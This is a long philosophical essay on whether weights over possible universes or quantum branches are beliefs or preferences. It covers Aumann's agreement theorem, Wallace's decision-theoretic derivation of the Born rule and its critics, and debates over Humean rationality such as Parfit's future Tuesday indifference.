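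Evidence changes P and Q in the same way, and one can mix them, as in Bolker's formulas, without changing any preference. Nesov concluded that the prior is as much a part of an agent's preferences as its utility is, so nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing a prior without considering values. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* noticed that this is close to Dai's caring interpretation.

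Nesov's mathematics is right, but his conclusion holds only for an agent who already has a complete set of preferences. Most people have no settled preference between the two machines until they have thought about whether quantum computers work. They form the preference partly from a probability, so they cannot start with the preference and decide how much of it to call probability.

### Anticipation, surprise and inference

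One can conclude from these results that there is no fact about which part of an agent's weighting is belief. Temperature scales with different zero points describe the same weather, and the choice of zero is a convention. If a probability is only a device for summarising choices, then Ida and Nora have the same attitudes, described in two ways.

This is hard to accept in the case of the man whose wife is ill. He bets on her survival but lies awake dreading her death. His dread is good evidence that he doesn't think she is safe, although it may not affect any bet he makes.

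Ida and Nora also differ in what they anticipate. Before the experiment with the small quantum computer, Ida's probability of seeing it work is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, while Nora's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Both would pay the same amount to run the experiment, but a success should surprise Nora much more. If nobody ever managed to build a large quantum computer, Nora would say she had expected this, while Ida might look for a mistake in the engineering.

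The discussion below Dai's post also involved anticipation. Someone asked the commenter who had threatened to adopt a wishful-thinking prior whether he would spend all his money on lottery tickets if it were proved that every possible world is real. If not, the questioner argued, he already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter answered that it would depend on what he would experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and it had failed. He took those memories as evidence that his future experience would also follow the simple pattern.

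His memories alone can't settle the matter, because in some worlds people remember a lifetime of failed wishes and then have every wish granted. He needs a weighting before he can ignore those worlds. The reply to him had already suggested that the preference for simple worlds may just be how it feels to care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. That may be true of some agents, but if anticipation were always a form of caring, the man in Aumann's example should feel confident that his wife will live, since he puts much more weight on money if she does.

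Anticipation therefore seems to distinguish belief from value, at least where the possibilities lead to different experiences. It is much less useful for universes that no one can compare by observation. The woman who leaves money to the distant hospital may think it probably has patients, or she may merely care a great deal about any it might have, but she anticipates the same life either way.

Her response to evidence doesn't help either, since she will never get any that bears on the planet, but her response to an argument might. Suppose a friend argues that universes with an inhabited second planet need longer programs, so she should give them less weight. If she thinks the argument might show that she was *wrong* about the planet, she is treating her weight as a belief. But people also change their values in response to arguments, and if she cares about simplicity, she might reduce the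 weight without thinking she had been mistaken about anything.

The clearest sign that an agent's beliefs and preferences are separate would be different answers about which measure is correct and which to use in decisions. Bob gives different answers, since he agrees with Alice about which measure is correct but decides by another. Somebody who thinks no measure is correct can't answer the first question. If she also thinks that both universes are real and contain her, she has no question left about what exists, only about which of the two she is in. The view that there is no fact about which part is belief and which is preference is most plausible in her case, because neither her choices nor her expectations about her own life depend on the answer.

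### What depends on the label

Even so, whether a difference is labeled belief or preference affects how two people should treat it. In 1976 Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the probabilities must be equal.

The proof assumes that Ann's probability *q* and Ben's probability *r* for an event are common knowledge. There is then a set of possibilities that both people know to contain the truth, and in which Ann's probability is *q* and Ben's is *r*, whatever either has learned. Their average probabilities over that set are therefore also *q* and *r*. Each average is the probability that the person's prior gives to the event, given that the truth lies in the set. Since Ann and Ben have the same prior, *q*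 equals *r*.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben both start with even odds on the slow universes, and each runs one test on a different small quantum computer. Ann's works, so her probability rises to 0.95. Ben's fails, so his falls to about 0.10. When they announce these numbers, each can work out the other's result. Combining the results brings both to about 0.65, which is below three quarters, so Ann gives up her plan to build the large quantum computer.

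If Ben had started with odds of 1:99, his final probability would be about 0.02. He and someone with a different prior could then know all of each other's evidence and still disagree. So if the weights are beliefs, it matters a lot whether rational people must share a prior. Aumann and many other economists assume they do, arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

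Faruk Gul criticized the common prior assumption in 1998. In Savage's theory, a person's probabilities get their meaning from her choices. But a common prior is supposed to describe people before they had any private information, and there was never a time when they made choices in that condition. Gul argued that the assumption is therefore contrary to Savage's approach, since it amounts to saying that everybody once had identical beliefs. Aumann replied that the assumption doesn't require such a time to have existed, because it can be expressed in terms of the beliefs people hold now.

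Betting provides one way to tell belief and preference apart. If there are finitely many possibilities, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit. This answers Gul's complaint that the common prior assumption has no meaning, but it doesn't show that rational people must have a common prior. The betting test also helps little with universes that look the same from inside, because nobody could ever find out who had won.

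Suppose Ann gives the slow universes a weight of 0.5 and Ben gives them 0.01. They agree that Ben will pay Ann $1 in slow universes and Ann will pay Ben 20 cents in fast ones. By their own weights, Ann gains an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = $0.40, and Ben gains 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 1, or about $0.19.

If only one universe is real and the weights are beliefs about which, either Ann or Ben will lose money. On Aumann's assumption, they should suspect that somebody has reasoned badly if both are still eager to bet. If both universes are real and the weights express caring, the bet is more like trading apples for oranges. Each gives up money in the universe they care about less than the other does, and neither has made a mistake. They only have to bargain over the price. Any payment from Ann between about one cent and a dollar would leave both better off, and no evidence could show that 20 cents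 is correct.

The label matters to anyone who has to decide for both Ann and Ben. In every universe, one of them wins what the other loses, so a planner who has one set of probabilities and counts everybody's dollars equally will see no benefit in the bet, even though both of them want it. Broome describes a general theorem that a group's preferences can be coherent and respect unanimous preferences only if everyone agrees about probabilities. He needs strong extra assumptions to prove it in Jeffrey's theory. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that two Bayesian agents can reach a compromise that is coherent and respects their shared preferences only under very restrictive conditions, even if their utilities are state-dependent, as long as those utilities are identifiable.

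One solution Broome discusses is to base the group's decisions on what people want, not what they believe. A planner who does this and treats the weights on universes as beliefs can replace Ann's and Ben's weights with better ones and ignore their wish to bet. A planner who treats the weights as preferences has to count them, but she doesn't have to give the group a single set of probabilities. She can add up the values Ann and Ben each put on the bet, $0.40 and $0.19, and approve it.

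## Whether one may care about the branches of a quantum universe as one likes

Quantum theory assigns a number to each branch of a single quantum universe. An agent can appeal to these numbers when she weighs the branches, whereas Ann and Ben had nothing to appeal to when they weighed slow universes against fast ones. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires her to care about each branch in proportion to its number.

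Suppose a physicist is about to measure the spin of an atom, which can come out up or down. Quantum mechanics gives each result an amplitude, here √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down. By the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude, so up has a probability of 2/3 and down has 1/3. On the usual account, the measurement produces only one result. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed to apply the theory's ordinary equations to the measurement as well. Under those equations both results occur, so afterwards there is one branch in which the physicist has seen up and another in which she has seen down. The surroundings pick up so many traces of the result that the two branches effectively stop influencing each other, a process called decoherence. The squared amplitudes remain as the weights of the branches, but it is not obvious what they could be probabilities of, since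 both results are certain to happen.

### Caring without uncertainty

Some of Everett's followers reply that the physicist should be unsure which of her two successors she will become. Greaves (2003) rejects this in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. A person can be uncertain only about a fact she doesn't know, and this physicist knows all the relevant facts. She will have one successor who sees up and one who sees down, and no further fact makes one of them the real her.

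She still has to make decisions that affect them both. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If the olives are worth −1 and the chocolate 1, and she gives up a weight of 2/3 and down a weight of 1/3, signing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so she shouldn't sign. If the weights were reversed, she should. Greaves holds that these weights are degrees of care. The physicist cares about both successors for the same reasons that anyone cares about her own future, but she cares about one more.

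This is Dai's caring reading applied to branches, except that Greaves thinks a rational agent must care about branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. She wants this rule partly to preserve the evidence for quantum mechanics. In Everett's theory, every possible series of results occurs in some branch, so without weights it is hard to see how any series could count for or against the theory. Greaves conjectures that caring weights can fill the role of probabilities. They determine the odds at which an agent will bet on a result. If the agent then revises her opinion of a theory in some way other than Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can make her lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument does not apply to an agent who refuses to revise her opinion at all.

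The philosopher Huw Price doubts that experiments can support the theory in this way. In *Probability in the Everett World*, he argues that an Everettian who sees one result learns nothing about the weights, because she knows that the other result has happened too. A worse problem arises if she compares Everett's theory with one on which only one of the two results happens, each with probability 1/2. Everett's theory makes it certain that somebody will see whatever she sees, so twenty measurements multiply the odds in its favour by 2^20, about a million, whatever the results are. Greaves concludes that nobody should update like this, but Price thinks this is ordinary updating and that the absurd conclusion counts against Everett's theory.

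Price also objects that Greaves's argument needs an agent who already has betting odds. The agent has no reason to choose one set of odds over another unless something favours one way of weighting the branches.

### Deriving the Born rule from preferences

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality itself favours one weighting. The philosopher David Wallace later turned this into a formal proof. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, considers an agent who knows that Everett's theory is true, knows the amplitudes, and ranks bets on measurements. Some of his axioms concern what she can do. For instance, she can arrange a measurement with any branch weights she likes, and she can erase the record of a result while keeping the reward. The others concern rationality:

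- Ordering: she can rank all acts consistently, as in Savage's theory.
- Diachronic consistency: if all her successors would be at least as happy with one later act as with another, she doesn't now prefer the plan that includes the other. If some of them would be happier with the first, she prefers the plan that includes it.
- Microstate indifference: she doesn't care about microscopic differences that make no difference on a large scale.
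- Branching indifference: she doesn't care about branching as such, so a measurement that leaves all her successors with the same reward is neither good nor bad.
- State supervenience: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which they leave her branch.
- Continuity: if she prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to the two acts don't alter this.

Suppose first that up and down both have amplitude √(1/2). Bet A pays $100 on up, and bet B pays $100 on down. After either bet, both successors erase every record of the spin. Either bet then leaves one branch with the money and one without it, each with amplitude √(1/2). Since A followed by erasure produces the same state as B followed by erasure, state supervenience requires the agent to be indifferent between the two procedures. Her successors don't mind the erasure, because it doesn't affect their money,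 so by diachronic consistency she doesn't mind it either. She must therefore also be indifferent between A and B without the erasure, so up and down count equally in her decisions.

This argument fails when the amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). After the erasure, the branch with the money would have the larger amplitude if she had bet on up and the smaller one if she had bet on down, so the two final states would differ. Wallace handles this case by dividing the larger branch. The successor who sees up can make a second measurement with two equally weighted results, neither of which affects her reward. This splits her branch into two, each with amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3).

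| | Branches with the reward | Branches without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on up | one of weight 2/3 | one of weight 1/3 |
| The same bet, after the second measurement | two of weight 1/3 | one of weight 1/3 |

By branching indifference, the successor doesn't care whether she makes the second measurement, and by diachronic consistency the original agent doesn't care either. If she makes it, there are three equal branches, which must count equally by the first argument. Two of them have the reward, so up must count for two thirds. The square in the Born rule comes from this even split. Each half has the original branch's amplitude divided by √2, so the squared amplitudes of the halves add up to that of the original, but the amplitudes don't.

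Other fractions work the same way, and Wallace extends the result to all weights. The agent can still like or dislike olives, but she can't choose the weights. Savage's theorem, by contrast, allows any coherent weights.

Wallace's theorem would also supply the kind of principle that Alice lacked in her case against Bob. Most philosophers assume that beliefs should match known chances, whereas Wallace claims to prove the corresponding rule for branches. Brown and Ben Porath quote the philosopher Simon Saunders, who calls the theorem "little short of a philosophical sensation".

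### Agents who reject the axioms

Critics have described agents who weigh branches in other ways, usually to test the proof rather than to recommend the policy. All but the last of these agents must reject at least one axiom.

| How the agent chooses | Axiom to reject |
|---|---|
| Cares equally about every branch | Branching indifference |
| Weights branches by the amplitudes of a different state | State supervenience |
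| Multiplies each branch's weight by her own fatness there | Diachronic consistency |
| Wants her successors to fare equally well | Diachronic consistency |
| Looks only at the best reward in any branch | Diachronic consistency and continuity |
| Is indifferent between all bets | None |

Equal care for every branch seems the most natural alternative, since all the successors are equally real. Deutsch's original argument ruled it out with an axiom called measurement neutrality, which requires the agent not to care how a measurement is carried out, as long as the quantity, the initial state and the payoffs stay the same. But a direct measurement of the atom might produce two branches, while an indirect one that links the atom to a second system might produce three, two of them with spin up. Someone who cares equally about each successor would give spin up a weight of 1/2 in the first case and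 2/3 in the second.

The physicist's indifference between two accurate instruments might be easy to defend if she were merely uncertain about the result. But Greaves's physicist cares about her successors, and it doesn't seem unreasonable to care how many of them there are. Greaves therefore concedes that, on her own interpretation, measurement neutrality is the weak point of the proof. Anyone who uses measurement neutrality to call the equal-care agent irrational is assuming the principle that the agent disputes.

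Greaves and Wallace have a better objection to the agent who cares equally about every branch, which is that there is no definite number of branches. Decoherence separates them only approximately, branching goes on continuously, and a slightly finer description can turn two branches into thousands without changing their total weight.

This relies on decoherence to define branches, and *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) raises the worry that the appeal to decoherence is circular. Branches never separate completely. Physicists ignore their remaining influence on each other because its amplitude is tiny, but that is a reason to ignore it only if amplitudes already measure importance.

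Greaves recommends accepting the Born rule almost as a starting point, because she could find no other plausible systematic rule. She compares following the rule to self-interest. People who don't care about their own futures tend to die out, and people who ignore the weights tend to die out in branches with large weights. Both groups can consistently reply that they don't care, which is the reply Dai gave Finney about people who bet on universes of low measure.

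Price thinks other systematic rules are easy to find. His "Heretic" takes the real quantum state, changes it in some fixed way, and applies the Born rule to the result. When up and down really have equal amplitudes, she might assign a weight of 1/3 to up and 2/3 to down, so she prefers bet B to bet A. She agrees that both bets lead to the same final state once the records are erased, but she still thinks B is the better way to get there. Price argues that Wallace can exclude her only by assuming that the real amplitudes are the right guide, which is what Wallace set out to prove.

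The Heretic has to care how a branch came about even after every trace of its origin is gone. This is unusual, but it isn't clearly irrational, since many people would rather own a painting by Vermeer than a perfect copy. Jansson also argues in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability* that state supervenience can't serve as a requirement of rationality unless one already relies on probabilistic ideas.

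Price has a less convincing objection to the same axiom. He thinks it would make an agent indifferent between winning and losing, because the winning and losing successors belong to one overall state. But the axiom compares acts rather than the positions of the two successors, and an act that pays both successors leaves a different state from one that pays neither.

The fatness rule comes from David Albert's *Probability in the Everett picture* (2010), which describes an agent who cares more about branches where she is fatter, because there is more of her there. Suppose two branches have equal quantum weight and she weighs 60 kilograms in each, but the successor who has won a bet could gain another 30. If that successor is indifferent to her own body weight, diachronic consistency requires the original agent to be indifferent too. But the original agent wants her successor to gain the 30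 kilograms, because this would raise the winning branch's share of the original agent's concern from 1/2 to 90/150, or 0.6. The rule therefore makes her preferences conflict with her successor's.

Diachronic consistency is harder to defend against people who care how rewards are spread across branches. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that branching is unlike ordinary uncertainty, where only one of the possible results happens. When all of them happen, the rewards go to actual people, and an agent may have preferences about who gets what. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes an egalitarian who would rather have successors with $2 and $3 than successors with $1 and $4, although the averages are equal. He cares how one successor's descendants fare compared with the other's, while each successor cares only about her own descendants, so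 his preferences can conflict with theirs.

Wallace accepts that such a conflict can be harmless if it is rare. But he thinks agents branch all the time, so an agent in general conflict with her successors couldn't carry out any plan. Finkelstein answers that nobody makes a decision every time they branch. He adds that an agent who follows the Born rule also has a concern her successors lack, because they don't care about the weight of the branch they are in.

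Adam Elga offered a similar case, which Wallace discussed in an earlier, unpublished paper. Somebody slightly prefers being a physicist to being a musician, but would most like to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) replies that preferences like this already occur without branching. A person with one piece of chocolate may prefer tossing a coin to choosing which of two friends gets it, and we can describe this by counting the fairness of the process as part of the outcome. But then the value of the physicist's life would depend on what happens in other branches, and Wallace's method cannot represent such a value because it compares rewards one branch at a time. Elga's agent and the egalitarian seem at most unusual, like parents who want their children to have different careers or equal incomes.

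Finkelstein's other two agents are stranger. The "Optimist" ranks bets by their best reward, so he is indifferent between a certain dollar and a dollar paid only in a branch of any weight above zero. If the weight is exactly zero, he prefers the certain dollar, which violates continuity. Since nobody can know that a weight is exactly zero, he could never act on that preference.

The "Stoic" supposes that after any bet there is some branch in which, by an absurdly unlikely quantum process, all the money in the universe ends up in his pocket. He expects to receive it whatever he does, so he has no preference between bets, and he satisfies every axiom. Wallace's theorem still holds for him, but only because it gives him a utility function on which everything has the same utility. Savage's axiom that a person isn't indifferent between everything would exclude him. Finkelstein objects that the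 derivation was meant to need no assumptions beyond quantum mechanics and rationality, and it is hard to call the Stoic, who would rather have a dollar than nothing, irrational for any reason except that he ignores the weights.

The physicist Adrian Kent argues more broadly, in *One world versus many* (2009), that if Savage's axioms don't fully describe rational behaviour in one uncertain world, a version for many worlds is unlikely to do better. He also agrees with Albert that a reason to *act* as if the world were a certain way doesn't show that it *is* that way. Physicists want the Born rule to explain the results they have recorded, and a rule about betting may not do that. *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud, 2011) replies that Kent's problems also arise for single-world theories. Even if both kinds of theory share these problems, that wouldn't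 show that the agents in the table are irrational.

### Not yet knowing the result

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive the Born rule from beliefs instead of preferences. They agree with Greaves that an experimenter who knows the state has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. But after the universe branches and before she looks at her detector, each branch contains a copy of her who doesn't know which branch she is in.

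The main assumption is that an observer's beliefs about a detector shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose one detector shows a heart or a diamond, another shows a club or a spade, and the two branches have equal amplitudes.

| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | heart, club | diamond, spade |
| Second detector rewired | heart, spade | diamond, club |

Rewiring the second detector shouldn't change the probability of a heart on the first. For the same reason, the probability of a spade on the second detector should be the same under either wiring. With the new wiring, the heart and the spade appear in the same branch, so they have the same probability. They must therefore have had the same probability under the original wiring, where they appear in different branches, so each branch gets one half.

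The assumption can also justify unequal weights. In another of their examples, Alice's detector measures one atom, and Bob's measures a second atom only if the first comes out "up". The two outcomes of each measurement have equal amplitudes. This produces three branches, two in which the first atom is up and one in which it is down. A person who counted branches would assign "up" a probability of 2/3, even though Bob's measurement doesn't affect Alice's detector. Sebens and Carroll's principle keeps the probability of "up" at 1/2. If the two "up" branches are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/4 and the "down" branch has 1/2, which are the branches' squared amplitudes.

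Someone who cares how many copies of her there are could still hold that Bob's measurement is relevant to Alice. The argument also requires Alice to branch before any news of the result reaches her. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that one can describe the same state as containing a single Alice until the news arrives, and Wallace prefers a version of that description.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows what an experimenter should believe after the branching, whereas the woman with the form has to decide beforehand. One can connect the two by requiring her to choose now as she would want to during the period of ignorance. Greaves accepts this principle, but thinks it hides the real reason for the choice, which is that the woman cares more about one successor. An egalitarian may reject the principle, because he can agree about the probability of being each successor and still want them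 to fare equally.

More recently, Isaac Wilhelm (2022) proposed that an agent's chances are whatever probabilities best summarise the results along her own branch. Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, objects that exact duplicates would then have different degrees of belief, and that the proposal doesn't tell an agent which to adopt. Suppose two copies of an experimenter are alike so far, but half of all results will be "up" along one copy's branch and nine tenths along the other's. On Wilhelm's proposal, the first should now expect "up" with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.9, although neither could find out which one she is. If Franklin is right, Wilhelm's chances can't replace the amplitudes as a guide to action, and Everettians still have to explain why anyone should care about amplitudes.

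### Branches and separate universes

In an unpublished paper that he no longer vouches for, Wallace asks how much of his argument depends on quantum mechanics. He imagines a universe that simply splits, with no amplitudes or other weights. If the agent erases the records after a two-way split, the final states are the same whichever branch she bet on, so the two branches must count equally. By the same argument, each branch of a three-way split must count for a third.

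Suppose a coin toss splits the universe into heads and tails, and a second toss then splits the heads branch again. Heads should count for 1/2, because the first split was into two. But once the agent has erased the records, the result is the same as if the universe had split into three at once, with two heads branches, so heads should count for 2/3. No weighting satisfies both requirements, so Wallace concludes that an agent in such a universe couldn't act rationally at all. Quantum weights remove the contradiction because the weights of the new branches always add up to the weight of the branch that split.

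The slow and fast universes of the bank key example lack the structure that Wallace's proof needs. In the equal-amplitude case, a bet on up and a bet on down lead to the same state because the successors can erase the only difference between their branches. Nobody can erase the difference between a universe that is slow to compute and one that is fast, so a payment in a slow universe never leads to the same result as a payment in a fast one. The proof for unequal amplitudes also needs an act that divides a branch into equal parts, but the inhabitants of a universe cannot divide its measure. There is also no agreed measure to divide, whereas all physicists calculate the same amplitudes from the same state. A buyer can therefore accept all of Wallace's axioms and still build either computer, depending on how much she cares about the slow universes.

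## Whether a preference can be irrational in itself

A buyer who cares little about slow universes can decline to give a reason only if preferences in general need none. David Hume defended the view that they need none in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort, and of preferring what one admits is the lesser good.

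Hume thought that reasoning deals with truth and falsehood, and that a desire is neither true nor false. Suppose a woman wants to stay off a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is about to collapse. On Hume's view, we can criticise her belief and call her desire unreasonable because it rests on that belief. Once she knows the facts, we can no longer call her desire unreasonable, whatever she wants.

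Most decision theorists still work with some version of Humeanism. *What's Special about Humeanism* describes it as the view that reasons ultimately depend on what an agent happens to desire, and calls it "the theory to beat". In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think people can rationally have any preferences at all, from moderate Humeans, who agree that no single preference is irrational but reject some combinations. For example, moderate Humeans think people shouldn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also think people shouldn't prefer an act that leads to a result they consider worse, unless they care about the acts themselves.

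Dai takes a moderate Humean view of preferences over universes. He agreed with Finney that preferences shouldn't be circular, but otherwise treated the weights someone gives to different universes like a taste in art.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that could explain this choice. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

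Parfit thought this preference was irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He had no objection to unusual tastes, such as loving cold showers, being unable to bear the squeak of chalk, or wanting there to be parsley on the moon just because one likes the idea. A person can even have a good reason to choose the worse of two pains, such as penance or a wish to become tougher, but the man in the example has no such reason.

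The example is bizarre, so Parfit compared it with more familiar attitudes. Many people care less about pain the further in the future it is, and he thought this might be defensible. But suppose a man cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He will choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but cares little about those a mile and a quarter away. Both men care less because of when or where the suffering happens, not because of what it is like, and both draw an arbitrary line. Parfit considered these the clearest cases of irrational concern.

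A Humean could answer that anyone who knew the facts and thought clearly would lose such preferences. If she makes this true by definition, she has conceded that the preferences are irrational. If she means it as a prediction, Parfit thought it might be wrong. He also thought that, even if the prediction is right, a complete theory of rationality should cover people who think clearly and keep such preferences.

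Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends the man. As Richard Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguished two ways to imagine him. If his preferences change at midnight, he spends Monday making sure that he will suffer on Tuesday and then spends Tuesday trying to escape, almost as if two people were fighting over one body. Street therefore also described Indy, whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. When something hurts him that day, he stays calm, like a monk detached from the pain of walking on hot coals. Indy never regrets his choices, and he is much less obviously irrational.

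Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Pain bothers him less on Tuesdays, so he has the ordinary preference for having it when he will suffer least. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell's purer case is a man who feels pain the same way every day but doesn't care about it on Tuesdays. Suppose this man can choose either intense suffering on Tuesday, while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he is really indifferent to Tuesday suffering, he will choose the intense suffering. Given the same choice, Indy either chooses the moderate suffering, which shows that he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, or chooses the intense suffering and no longer seems reasonable.

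Chappell's pure case is the right one to judge because it isolates the preference itself. But the man in that case can be perfectly consistent, so if he is irrational, reason requires more than consistency. An earlier post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), describes his preference as ad hoc because it fails to treat like cases alike, and suggests that a more coherent set of desires would not include it. Savage's axioms require a much weaker kind of coherence. The man can also use the fact that one case falls on a Tuesday to deny that the cases are alike.

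A trader could exploit some of these people, but not all of them. Suppose the man who favours the next 12 months expects two weeks of pain in 11 months. He will pay a dollar to exchange it for three weeks of pain in 13 months. Two months later, both dates are less than a year away, so he will pay another dollar to change back. He has lost two dollars and faces the same pain as before. Parfit's original man could lose money in the same way, by paying once before midnight and once after. But Chappell's man would keep to his first choice. Being open to this kind of exploitation is therefore a sign that someone's preferences shift over time, and an arbitrary preference need not shift.

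Parfit's charge is also weaker than it sounds, because he used "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. Someone could accept that her weighting of universes is open to criticism and still act on it. Parfit's later paper *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) separates what people have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to want, which depends on their beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into a canal, though he has no reason to. Similarly, if some unknown fact makes slow universes matter as much as fast ones, a buyer who neglects the slow ones could be mistaken without being irrational. Bob would not have this excuse, because he already agrees with Alice about the correct measure.

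### Broome's argument about consistency

Broome's objection to moderate Humeans concerns consistency, the one thing they require, and doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to strange preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains it with the example of Maurice, who is planning a holiday. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering.

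These preferences seem circular, but Maurice says that staying home is a different outcome in each choice, because it makes him look like a coward if he turns down mountaineering but not if he turns down Rome.

| Choice | With three outcomes | With four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home beats Rome | Home after turning down Rome beats Rome |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome beats mountaineering | Rome beats mountaineering |
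| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering beats home | Mountaineering beats home after turning down mountaineering |
| Result | A circle | A ranking from best to worst |

With four outcomes, he ranks staying home after turning down Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying home after turning down mountaineering last.

Sometimes a finer description of the options is clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but picks the small apple over the big one. This isn't irrational, because the host will eat whatever the guest leaves, and the guest takes the small apple to be polite.

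But the same method removes *every* circle. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, and we include the rejected option in the description of each outcome. There are then six outcomes, such as "A rather than B" and "A rather than C", and each appears in only one choice. The rule against circles applies only to choices linked by a shared outcome, so it never applies to the choices this person can actually make.

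To give the rule some content, Broome suggests two ways to limit these descriptions. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any description, but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in this way. Either way, some individual preferences must count as irrational. It might be irrational, for instance, for Maurice to care which holiday he turned down. A Humean can't accept this, since she thinks no preference is irrational on its own. Broome concludes that she must become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

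The argument also threatens subjective Bayesians who require only coherence. The woman whose two bets on the weather together cost $1.20 and return $1 seemed inconsistent. But she could reply that she enjoys winning, so a dollar she wins by betting is better than a dollar somebody hands her. If so, she has bought some enjoyment for 20 cents and has not contradicted herself. To maintain that she is inconsistent, a subjectivist must say either that she shouldn't care how she gets the dollar, which adds a requirement on her preferences beyond coherence, or that she doesn't really care, which needs evidence about her mind.

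Showing that someone can be exploited doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Maurice has a place on the mountaineering trip. He pays a dollar to go to Rome instead, then a dollar to stay home, and then, when a trader offers him the mountains again, a third dollar to go there. He is three dollars poorer and has the trip he started with. By his own account, though, the last offer made staying home worse, because he could no longer do so without looking like a coward. He thinks the third dollar was well spent. Before we can say he was exploited, we have to decide whether staying home after that offer counts as a different option from staying home before it.

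Mamou discusses a reply by the philosopher James Dreier, who would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between staying home after turning down Rome and going mountaineering. If he prefers staying home, his circular preferences reflect something he cares about. If he never noticed the circle, or noticed it but didn't care about what he was turning down, he is irrational.

Mamou objects that people whose choices make sense can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She likes Rome but gets homesick there when she knows she could have stayed home. Her story doesn't imply that she would prefer home to mountaineering in Dreier's imaginary choice, so she may fail the test even though her choices are as reasonable as Maurice's.

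Mamou's own defence of moderate Humeans is that decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent. Whether that description is right is a separate question. A Humean can therefore insist that Maurice describe his options as he really sees them, without objecting to anything he cares about.

This seems a good answer for Maurice, because people can usually find out whether he is afraid of looking like a coward. But then consistency constrains only people whose concerns are reasonably definite, and many people have never decided which differences between universes matter to them. If someone's preferences among bets on slow and fast universes seem circular, there may not yet be a fact about whether a more detailed description of the bets would match her concerns.

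### Wishful thinking, universe B and slow universes

In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a commenter tested how much freedom Dai's view allows by threatening to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior. According to science, the world may do horrible things to him, including killing him. He argued that if no fact makes one prior correct, he might as well care only about worlds where everything goes his way. There are infinitely many of these, and he didn't see why he should spend energy on worlds where it is hard to win. He also asked why orderly worlds should matter more than, say, worlds where people get what they want by covering themselves in red paint.

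Replies in defence of Dai's view said that this was presumably not his actual prior. They said he also cares about less convenient worlds and wants to make decisions that improve them. They added that he doesn't give everything infinite utility, although his argument would support that just as well. One reply attributed wishful thinking to evolution. It said the brain rewards people for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning, so they miscalculate what their own prior implies.

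These are good reasons to think that the commenter doesn't have a wishful-thinking prior, but they don't show what would be wrong with having one. Whether his wishes come true obviously matters to him, so a prior that separates worlds on that basis isn't arbitrary in the way that singling out Tuesdays is. It is still strange, because it excludes exactly the worlds where he has problems to solve. In a world where he gets everything he wants whatever he does, he has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

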